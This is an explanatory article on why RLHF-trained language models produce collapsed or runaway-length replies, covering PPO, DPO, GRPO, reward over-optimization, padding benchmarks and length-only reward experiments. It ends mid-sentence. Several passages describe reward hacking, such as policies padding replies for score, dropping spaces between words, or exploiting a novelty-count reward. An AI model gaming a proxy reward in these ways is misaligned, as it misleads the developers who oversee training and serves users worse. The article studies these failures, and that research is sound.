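# Very short and runaway replies in language models trained with RLHF, and what causes them

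## How RLHF works and where the length of a reply enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce replies that score well on a measure learned from human judgements. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it did much to turn such models into chat assistants. Sometimes the training shortens replies until they carry almost no information, or lengthens them until they are full of filler or never stop. Researchers have blamed these failures on the reward signal, the training data, the size of the model, the training algorithm and the starting model.

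A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step. Without further training, a model continues whatever text it receives, in the style of the web pages it learned from. RLHF changes this in three stages.

### The three stages

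*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate example replies that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the SFT model then serves as the reference model for measuring how far later training moves the model.

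In the second stage people compare replies. Labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, with a label for the better one. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. These pairs train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

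P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are the two replies, r(A) is the score of reply A, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts a difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made. Only differences between scores affect the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the examples their contractors wrote scored zero on average.

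The formula has no term for length, accuracy or tone, but anything that tends to separate preferred replies from rejected ones can affect the score. The labels are also noisy; the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The third stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training, now called the policy, writes replies to prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximise is:

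expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

"Expected reward" is the average score of the replies that the policy writes to the prompts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is computed from replies that the policy writes. For each reply, the probability under the policy is divided by the probability under the reference model, and the natural logarithms of these ratios are averaged over many replies. The result is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a reply is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.05 the penalty for that reply is 0.23 points of reward.

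*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and without the penalty the policy may settle on a handful of high-scoring answers. The penalty is also connected to length, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token.

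### How a reply ends

The objective does not set a length. A reply ends when the policy samples the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary entry that can be drawn at any step. Small changes in this token's probability have large effects on length. If the probability were a constant 1% at each step, replies would average 100 tokens; at 2% they would average 50, and at 0.5%, 200. In real models the probability depends on the text, and is close to zero mid-sentence and high after a finished answer, but small changes still compound over many steps.

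Training also caps the number of tokens in a reply, because generation takes time and memory. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a reproduction of an early OpenAI experiment in which models summarise Reddit posts. The policy always generated 53 tokens. The code then discarded everything after the first end-of-sequence token and sent what remained to the reward model. A summary without that token received a fixed score of −1.

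Engineers give unfinished replies a flat score because the reward model in this set-up learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-sequence token, which those replies lack. Its scores at other positions were nearly always negative and meant nothing; in one reply they ran as low as −7 before reaching 0.65 at the end. *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on a training library of that name, also lists the practice of reading the reward only at the end-of-text token. The choice of flat score matters because a harsh penalty for reaching the cap also rewards stopping early. On the other hand, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that if the cap regularly cuts replies short, the reward model receives text unlike anything it trained on and its scores become unpredictable.

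During SFT, models learn to stop if the examples contain the end-of-sequence token and the training loss includes it. Huang and colleagues describe a common practice that prevents this, independently of the reward. Software pads short examples to a common length with a filler token, which it ignores when computing the loss. Many programmers reuse the end-of-sequence token as the filler, so the code also ignores the real endings, and the model often keeps writing summary text without stopping.

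In an example from the same paper, a model without any fine-tuning was given a post from someone who had fallen for a friend. It repeated the question, began an answer, and then wrote near-identical sentences until it reached the length cap. The reward model scored this text at −6.7, the SFT model's one-sentence summary at −3.4, and the summary after reinforcement learning at 2.9.

### PPO, DPO and GRPO

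Classical RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which treats each token as an action and compares the reward that follows with the prediction of a value function. The value function is a second trained network that predicts, at every token, the reward still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value before the update. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) count four networks that must work together: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. They recommend watching reply length, KL divergence and the policy's perplexity, because these indicate a run's stability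 better than the reward score does.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor sampling. Rafailov and colleagues use the exact solution of the objective above to express the reward through the policy itself. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a reply and the reference model's. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that can be computed directly on preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and updates are larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Because the policy generates no replies during this training, there is no generation cap and there are no new replies in which a drift in length would show, so the lengths in the fixed dataset matter more.

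Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) still samples replies but does not use a value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, partly to save memory and partly because a value function that is accurate at every token is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, with each reply capped at 1,024 tokens. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the replies score 1 and half score 0, the first half receive about +1 and the rest about −1. Every token in a reply receives the same value, so the algorithm does not distinguish the tokens that determined the answer from padding. GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and the loss averages over the tokens of each reply.

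### Rewards that come from checking an answer

Much of the recent evidence on length comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which was named in *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* gave a reply to a mathematics problem 10 points if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and applied a penalty of 10 to a reply with no end-of-sequence token. It used PPO for training, whereas most later systems use GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

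Comparing RLHF with RLVR is close to a controlled test of what causes length failures. RLVR uses the same algorithms, end-of-sequence token and cap, but its score doesn't include human preference for thorough-looking answers. If replies still drift in length under RLVR, a reward model's bias toward long text cannot be the reason, and the algorithm or the task is a more likely cause.

The comparison between RLVR and RLHF has limits. Longer working may produce more correct answers in mathematics, so growth in length under RLVR can be a gain in skill, whereas the same growth in a chat reply would be padding. RLVR runs also often omit the KL penalty, and those runs provide little evidence about how the reference model constrains training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves the penalty out "to encourage exploration", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it too, though *DéjàQ* (2026)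 keeps it in the objective. The scores differ as well. When the replies in a GRPO group are all right or all wrong, RLVR gives them equal scores and the model learns nothing from the group. A reward model's scores almost never tie, and dividing by a small standard deviation can greatly magnify a trivial difference, including one that comes from length. An RLVR result about an algorithm's arithmetic should therefore carry over to RLHF better than a result about reply length.

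### Over-optimization

All these methods train against a stand-in for what people want. Over-optimization means training past the point where a higher reward score still means better replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. He explains that an over-optimized model does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer tracks the goal. One of his examples is a verbose, confident reply that scores well but is no more helpful.

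Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They then trained GPT-3 policies with PPO against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed the curve d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold score falls as the policy moves further from its starting point.

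These were GPT-3 models, but the pattern has since appeared well outside that setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to results from DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The Tulu 3 team found that average benchmark scores generally fell as RLVR policies moved further from their starting point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 curve as its closest empirical precedent.

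Over-optimization can make replies longer or shorter, because a policy moves towards whatever the score overvalues. That may be long text, short text or something that nobody thought to measure. In two runs with one-billion-parameter models, Huang and colleagues found policies that earned unusually high reward but whose summaries lost to human-written ones in more than 80% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. Those policies had left out the spaces between words.

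RLHF can produce replies of the wrong length for five reasons. The model may learn the wrong length from its data. In the Reddit experiment, for example, the SFT summaries were at most 53 tokens long, while replies in the preference pairs were up to 169. The reward may favor longer or shorter replies regardless of content. The model may lack the capacity to improve its content, which leaves length as the easiest way to raise the score. The loss may spread one score over many tokens in a way that treats long and short replies unequally. Finally, the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model may be too weak to prevent drift, or so strong that the policy keeps a starting model's inability to end its replies.

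## What the two failures look like, and when a change in length is a fault

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced both failures with a single model and algorithm by changing the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts sound as well as text, to answer multiple-choice questions about audio clips. They ran GRPO for 400 steps with eight replies per question, a cap of 1,024 tokens and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

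In the plain GRPO run, a reply earned 0.9 points for the right answer and 0.1 for placing its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. Average length held steady briefly, then fell almost to zero. Another run added a rubric score worth up to 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, took each audio clip as input, wrote yes-or-no criteria for good reasoning about it and checked the replies against them. It dropped any criterion that all eight replies met or all eight missed, and wrote new ones as the policy improved. Average length climbed, became unstable and then shot up. Yu and colleagues call this growth unbounded, although no reply could exceed the length cap. Their full method kept the rubric score and added a length term, 0.15 × (1 − n/256), where n is the number of reasoning tokens. In that run, average length stayed within a narrow band.

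Under the plain reward, a right answer scores 1.0 with 500 tokens of reasoning or none, so reasoning raises the score only if it makes right answers more frequent. This removes one incentive to write at length, but it doesn't explain the fall in length, because the plain reward doesn't favor brevity either. With the rubric score, longer reasoning can meet more criteria, and there is no penalty for the extra tokens. With the length term, 256 tokens of reasoning score 0.15 less than no reasoning, and 1,024 tokens score 0.60 less, which is more than the rubric score can add.

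Even with either failure, the model was more accurate after training than before. On MMAU, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about speech, sound and music, the starting model got 65.2% right, the plain GRPO run 75.2%, the run without the length term 77.2% and the full method 78.0%. The four ranked in the same order on two other benchmarks.

The collapsed run would satisfy someone who wanted only the letter of the correct option, but not someone who wanted to check the answer. For example, one question was why an uncle says his last line in a recording. The plain GRPO model replied in one sentence that he wants to explain that he is imitating Superman. This was wrong, and it gave the reader nothing to check. The model trained with the full method went through the conversation and correctly concluded that the uncle had mistaken his nephew's correction for praise.

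### Four kinds of faulty reply

Average length shows whether replies are too short or too long, but not what form the failure takes. The table describes four forms, using invented replies to the question "Which planet is the largest, and how do astronomers know?"

| Form | What the reader sees | How the reply ends |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive or generic reply | "That is an interesting question with many sides to it." | End-of-sequence token |
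| Bare answer | "Jupiter." | End-of-sequence token |
| Padding | Praise for the question, the answer, a list of facts about Jupiter, then the answer again as a summary | End-of-sequence token |
| Run-on output | A good answer, followed by a new quiz question, its answer, and another question | Usually at the cap |

Evasive replies and bare answers both result from short collapse, in which reply length falls during training until the replies carry little or no information. A bare answer can still be right and get full marks from a program that checks answers. An evasive reply fails that check, so evasive replies should spread mainly where the reward comes from a person's judgement or a model of it. The collapsed run of Yu and colleagues must have produced mostly bare answers, because it got three quarters of the questions right, which evasive replies could not have done.

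A generic reply is sometimes correct. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) treats "What do you need help with?" as the best response to a user who types only "help". The same reply to a detailed question would be a failure. Nearly identical replies to unrelated prompts are therefore a sign that a policy has collapsed.

Padding means finished, fluent replies that are longer than their content needs. Run-on output means replies that continue past where they should stop, like text from the model before RLHF. The model may write another question, write the user's next message, or repeat a sentence until the software halts it.

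Padded replies and run-on output are both too long, but they need different explanations. A padded reply shows that the model is able to stop, since it produced the end-of-sequence token when its text was complete. Training made the longer text more probable, and an obvious candidate for the cause is a reward or an algorithm that favours length. In run-on output, the model continues after the answer is complete instead of producing the end-of-sequence token. This can happen without any preference for length if the model never learned to end its replies, for example because of the filler-token mistake in SFT.

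Removing a preference for length from the reward should shorten padded replies but have little effect on inherited run-on output. Teaching the model to produce the end-of-sequence token should shorten the run-on output, with little effect on padding.

A low cap on length makes padded and endless replies look alike, because a padded reply of 1,500 tokens and an endless one both stop at 1,024. Generating the replies again with a higher cap separates them, since the padded reply then reaches its end. In the audio experiments, accuracy is indirect evidence of which failure occurred, because the required format puts the answer after the reasoning, so a reply that never finishes cannot be right. The model whose replies grew sharply still answered 77.2% of the MMAU questions correctly, so most of its test replies must have ended properly, and the growth was mainly padding. However, the tests used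 the most probable token at each step, whereas training sampled tokens at random and may have produced more unfinished replies.

### Measurements that tell the forms apart

Most training software plots average reply length, which can look normal even when every reply is faulty. Suppose an SFT model writes replies of 300 to 700 tokens, with an average of 520. After RLHF, a developer samples 1,000 replies with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Half of them have collapsed to 20 tokens and half reach the cap. The average is (20 + 1,024) / 2 = 522, close to the original 520. The median is also 522, because with an even number of replies it is the midpoint of the two middle values, here 20 and 1,024. The problem is visible in the 10th and 90th percentiles, which are 20 and 1,024, and in a histogram, which shows two spikes with nothing between them.

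Yu and colleagues plot only the average length. Their full method reaches 78.0% accuracy, so half of its test replies can't be missing an answer. Chat training has no such check, so there we have to plot the distribution of lengths.

Two further measures are the share of replies that the software cut off at the cap and the share that the model ended with the end-of-sequence token. In the example each is 50%. They add up to 100% in a simple set-up, but many systems also halt generation at a particular string or when they detect a loop. A reply that stops that way is shorter than the cap even though the model did not end it, so the cut-off share can be low even if the model has not learned to stop. As the cut-off share rises, average length becomes less informative, because the cap hides how long the replies would have become.

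KL divergence from the reference model helps show where a fault came from. If most replies hit the length cap while KL is close to zero, the policy still behaves like the reference model, so the fault was there before RLHF. If KL has risen along with the share of replies cut off, the policy changed during training.

However, total KL divergence can mislead when replies shrink, because it adds up over fewer tokens. If a collapsed policy always ends its reply at once, and the reference model did so 1% of the time, the total KL is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A policy that still writes sound 1,000-token replies, with an average KL of 0.01 per token, has a higher total of 10. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the order, to 4.6 against 0.01, so a developer needs both the total and the figure per token.

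Judging whether longer replies are better requires comparing quality at equal length, which these numbers don't do. The simplest method is to sort replies into bands by length and compare the policy with the reference model within each band. If the policy wins overall but not within the bands, its advantage is associated with the added length.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a regression to correct for reply length. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge model chooses between two models' replies to the same instruction. Borisov and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that GPT-4, as the judge, tends to prefer the longer of two replies of comparable quality. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice, with a separate term for the difference in length, and calculated the win rate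 with that term removed. As a simplified example, suppose two models are equally good but one writes more, and the extra length adds 0.8 inside the sigmoid function. The wordier model's raw win rate is 69%, which falls to 50% when the length term is removed.

The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) reports that the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and that open models trained with RLHF lost the most under the correction. The rise suggests that the judge model favored longer replies more than people do. It is weaker evidence about how much people favor them, because the Arena ranking used here may partly reflect the same preference.

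More recently, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* used a regression of this kind on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. DatologyAI, a data-selection company, trained models of one to four billion parameters on data it had selected and on the original dataset. At equal output length, the models trained on the selected data were 17.55 percentage points more accurate. The company is testing its own product, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.

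The same work shows where comparing replies of equal length stops working. DatologyAI's four-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per reply and got 69.1% right, while Qwen3.5-4B, an open model of similar size, wrote 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right. Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, which left too few replies of equal length to compare. A policy whose reply length has collapsed or exploded also has too few replies that match its reference model's in length. Equal-length comparison works for moderate drift, but judging severe failures requires reading the replies or checking the answers.

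### How much released models pad

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues built, measures padding with prompts that need almost no text in reply. It has 304 English prompts in three categories: 60 are empty or unclear, such as a row of dots or the word "help", 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the team wrote the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A reply's score is the number of characters it has beyond that minimum, or zero if it is no longer. The team then averaged the median scores of the three categories. The character count excludes formatting marks, and it excludes hidden reasoning where the provider reports it separately.

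The test covered 76 model configurations, all available by the end of December 2025. The selection below shows the median number of excess characters for each, with the lowest overall score first.

| Model | Overall | Unclear prompt | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
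| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the briefest model in the test. OpenAI trained it with RLHF too, so RLHF does not inevitably produce padding. Models also pad on different kinds of prompts. GPT-5 was the most concise model on single facts but among the wordier ones on unclear prompts, where models tend to guess at a meaning instead of asking. Given only the number 42 as a prompt, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man before asking whether the user had a question. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named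 Alexander Fleming and went on to describe the contaminated dish, the Oxford team, wartime production and the Nobel Prize.

Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on padding in the visible reply. Padding barely changed for GPT-5.2 (from 86.8 to 89.8), halved for DeepSeek V3.2 (from 426.2 to 215) and tripled for Qwen-Plus (from 267.3 to 800.3).

Borisov and colleagues see a mild upward trend over time among the 57 models with known release dates. The correlation is 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and with so few models it could easily be chance. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the research institute Epoch AI reported much faster growth in 2025, with output on benchmark questions lengthening by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 for reasoning models. Many benchmark questions are hard, so some of that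 growth may be useful work, whereas on YapBench nearly all of it would be padding. Developers have also begun to give customers some control over length. OpenAI has a reasoning effort setting, and moving it from medium to high produces about 1.6 times as many tokens.

YapBench is limited as evidence about RLHF because it tests finished products, which differ in their data, size and every stage of training. It can show that a model pads its replies, but not why. It also does not check whether replies are correct, on the grounds that nearly any model can answer these prompts. And because it reports medians, a model could score well even if it occasionally fails to stop, a fault that would show up in the longest few percent of replies.

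### When more length is an improvement

Some researchers regard growth in length as a gain. According to Borisov and colleagues' summary, Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that, for chat, judge models prefer longer replies mainly because those replies contain more information. If that is right, a correction for length also removes some real merit, and length-controlled AlpacaEval underrates a model whose replies are longer because they contain more information. A judge can reward information and also give some undeserved credit for length. Scores match human votes more closely after the correction, which indicates that at least part of the credit was undeserved.

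The argument is stronger for reasoning. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that a model solving a hard problem has to try an approach, test it and sometimes go back. They use the number of different ten-token sequences in a reply as a rough count of its distinct steps. A reply cannot contain more of these sequences than it has tokens, so a short reply limits how much the model can try. Long replies are also improbable. If the end-of-sequence token always had at least some fixed probability, the chance of reaching a given length would fall exponentially with that length, and training would rarely sample the long attempts the model needs to learn from. This second point is less certain, because in real models that probability can drop almost to zero.

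One training method applies a length penalty only to wrong answers. A wrong answer loses points if it is shorter than a target, which is the starting model's length on that problem plus a fixed amount. An answer 3,000 tokens below the target loses 0.1 point. A separate penalty applies to heavy repetition.

The results support the idea. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its update for a whole reply instead of for each token. Adding the length incentive raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 53.8%, and a second stage with a higher cap raised it to 56.3%. The average on three tests outside mathematics rose from 66.1% to 67.6%. With ordinary GRPO, the mathematics average rose from 43.6% to 46.9%, but the score on AIME 25, a set of competition problems, fell from 18.7% to 16.4%.

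This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the incentive and accuracy then rose. With the length incentive alone, accuracy still improved, but a growing share of each reply was repetition, so the team added the second penalty. Counting new ten-token sequences cannot show whether the added text is useful or padding, because fluent filler also consists of new sequences. When the researchers rewarded that count directly, the policy learned to exploit it.

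Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, tried to remove the length that GRPO training adds. They worked with Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model already trained by SFT to write long solutions. During 100 steps of GRPO, replies to the training problems grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000, even though the reward was higher for shorter correct answers and included a penalty for repetition. On AIME 25, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.4% and average length from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, replies became 62% longer and accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

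Comparing replies to different questions cannot show whether length helps, because harder questions produce both longer replies and more errors. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore compared replies to the same question, using the GRPO-trained version of the model. On 72% of the AIME 25 questions that had both right and wrong replies, the longer replies were more likely to be wrong. This does not prove that length causes errors, because a model may keep writing when it cannot find the answer. That would fit earlier findings, cited by Borisov and colleagues, that wordy answers tend to accompany uncertainty.

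Their method, group filtered policy optimization (GFPO), samples up to 24 replies to each question and keeps at most the eight shortest. Only the kept replies affect the update, and the usual reward determines which of them become more probable. GFPO removed between 46% and 71% of the length that GRPO had added, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy held. Ranking replies by reward per token instead of by length removed 71% to 85%. Sampling more replies was essential, since keeping six of the usual eight removed only 1.8% of the added length on AIME 25.

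These percentages are shares of the increase, not of the whole reply. On AIME 25, removing 46% of the 3,900 added tokens leaves replies of about 13,000 tokens, still about 2,100 longer than before GRPO. The experiment shows that much of the growth was unnecessary, but not whether the rest was useful.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differed at the start. Wang and colleagues' largest gain was 4.4 points, with a base model, compared with 2.0 points for a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been trained further. Phi-4-reasoning was writing more than 10,000 tokens per competition problem before GRPO began, and had more filler to remove. The audio experiments show that, within one model, a length term can be weighted too lightly or too heavily. As Yu and colleagues increased the weight on theirs, MMAU accuracy rose from 77.4% at 0.05 to 78.0% at 0.15,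 then dropped to 77.2% at 0.20. The differences are small, but scores on the other two benchmarks also fell at the highest weight.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In DatologyAI's comparison of models with two and four billion parameters, ordinary wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight task groups. Models that reasoned step by step beat the concise ones in four groups at two billion parameters and in one at four billion.

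A change in length is therefore a fault when the user would lose nothing if it were undone. In mathematics, researchers can test this by shortening the replies and counting correct answers. In chat, whether the change is a fault depends on the request. Three sentences about Jupiter's diameter, mass and moons answer a user who asked what Jupiter is like, but they are padding if the user only asked which planet is the largest.

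## The case that the reward model causes runaway length

The most common explanation of padding is that the reward model scores longer replies higher, so training makes them more probable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Raters find complex answers hard to judge and may treat length as a sign of thoroughness, even when a shorter answer is better. The reward model learns this link from their choices. It also has to reduce accuracy, relevance and every other quality to one number, which captures length more easily than conciseness. The policy can then raise its score by adding text, which is easier than improving the content.

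For *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities* (2024), Zheng, Sun and colleagues trained the open model Mistral 7B with PPO at ByteDance. They call some large rises in reward score "unhealthy", mainly because the policy had shifted towards excessively long replies. They observed this in training runs, not in an experiment designed to separate length from quality.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2024) argues from experiments that length accounts for much of what RLHF achieves, and that the reward model is the main reason. Earlier teams had noticed that RLHF lengthens replies but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

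### Comparing rewards at equal length

The experiments used SFT versions of Llama-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. The team trained a reward model on each of three sets of preference pairs and ran PPO against each reward model, usually for 150 to 200 steps with β = 0.04. To save memory, they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights.

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, with labels from people.
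- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one better than the other, for example by asking for an unhelpful reply.

Replies got longer on all three datasets. The reward also rose, but this alone doesn't show whether the replies got better or only longer. The team therefore sorted replies from the SFT model and the PPO policy by length into 20-token buckets and calculated how much the average reward rose from one model to the other within each bucket. They then averaged these rises, weighting each bucket by its number of replies, and divided the result by the total rise in reward.

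Suppose the SFT model writes 80 replies of about 110 tokens, which score 0 on average, and 20 replies of about 210 tokens, which score 1. After PPO, the model writes 20 short replies that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1. The average score has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, but the average within each length group has risen by only 0.1. About 14% of the improvement is therefore independent of length, and the rest comes from writing more long replies.

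| Dataset | Average length before PPO | Average length after PPO | Total reward gain | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27.2% |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is the most striking result, but it is based on little data because PPO had lengthened the replies so much that few fell into the same length buckets as the SFT replies. The same was true on Stack. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with β at 0.12, which kept the policy closer to the SFT model. The share of the improvement that remained at equal length was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. They write in their introduction that the improvement disappears at equal length on two datasets. That fits WebGPT better than RLCD, where a fifth to a quarter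 of the improvement remained.

The Stack result also needs care because the tests capped replies at 256 tokens. An average of 257 means nearly every reply reached the cap. The team describes these replies as unboundedly long, and the examples they print break off mid-sentence. Some of the extra length may be run-on output rather than padding. The SFT replies on Stack were already close to the cap, so the policy had little room to raise its reward through length. This may partly explain why so much of the reward gain came from other features.

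On WebGPT, replies were capped at 156 tokens during training but averaged 230 in testing, where the cap was higher. The reward model never scored text beyond token 156 in training, so it could not have favored that text directly. A likely explanation is that training made the end-of-sequence token less probable early in a reply, and that this carried over to later positions.

A gain due to length can still have value. On a WebGPT question about which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed why a magnet would not separate glass, cups, or salt and sand. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy wrote a long paragraph that added, among other things, that falling out of bed could cause an injury.

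### Rewarding nothing but length

If PPO improves replies mainly by lengthening them, a reward that measures only length should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply and L is a target length. The reward is 1 when the reply has L tokens and falls steadily as the reply gets shorter or longer than that. With the WebGPT target of 156, a reply of 100 tokens scores 0.64 and a reply of 118 scores 0.76. The target was 250 tokens for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The team kept the KL penalty but also ran a version without it.

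They also drew eight replies to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest, which raises length without reinforcement learning. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each method's replies with ordinary SFT replies on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's win rate and average reply length in tokens. A method no better than the SFT model would win 50% of comparisons.

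| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT replies | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward produced a win rate within two percentage points of the learned reward model's on every dataset. On WebGPT, the length-only reward added 18 tokens per reply and the learned reward model added 130, so most of the growth under the learned reward model did little for the win rate.

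Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favor long replies. The longest-of-eight comparison partly tests this. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT replies were longer than those of the length-only policy but did about as well as ordinary SFT replies (within two points), so the annotators must have been responding to something besides length. On Stack, the four methods produced similar lengths and similar win rates, so a preference for long replies could by itself explain that result.

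Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why a reward for length would improve anything else. Repetitive or broken text is improbable under the SFT model, so the policy incurs a smaller penalty if it reaches the target length by writing fuller descriptions. The results without the penalty support this on RLCD, where replies grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%. The support is weaker on WebGPT, where the win rate was 53%, and absent on Stack, where removing the penalty made almost no difference.

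In this experiment, a length-only reward was enough to match the win rate of these learned reward models under this panel. The reward models had still learned something beyond length, at least on Stack and RLCD. They predicted the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out WebGPT pairs, 70% of Stack pairs and 80% of RLCD pairs, while always choosing the longer reply would have been right in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. But PPO gained little from what they had learned beyond length that the annotators could detect.

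*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites this experiment as evidence that a reward based only on length reproduces most of the improvement from RLHF in chat. That is accurate for the runs in the table, but the improvement there was only eight to 13 points above an even split. A better reward model might have outperformed the length-only reward by a wider margin.

### Changing PPO instead of the reward model

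Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop the growth by changing PPO while keeping the same reward models. They made four changes, one at a time:

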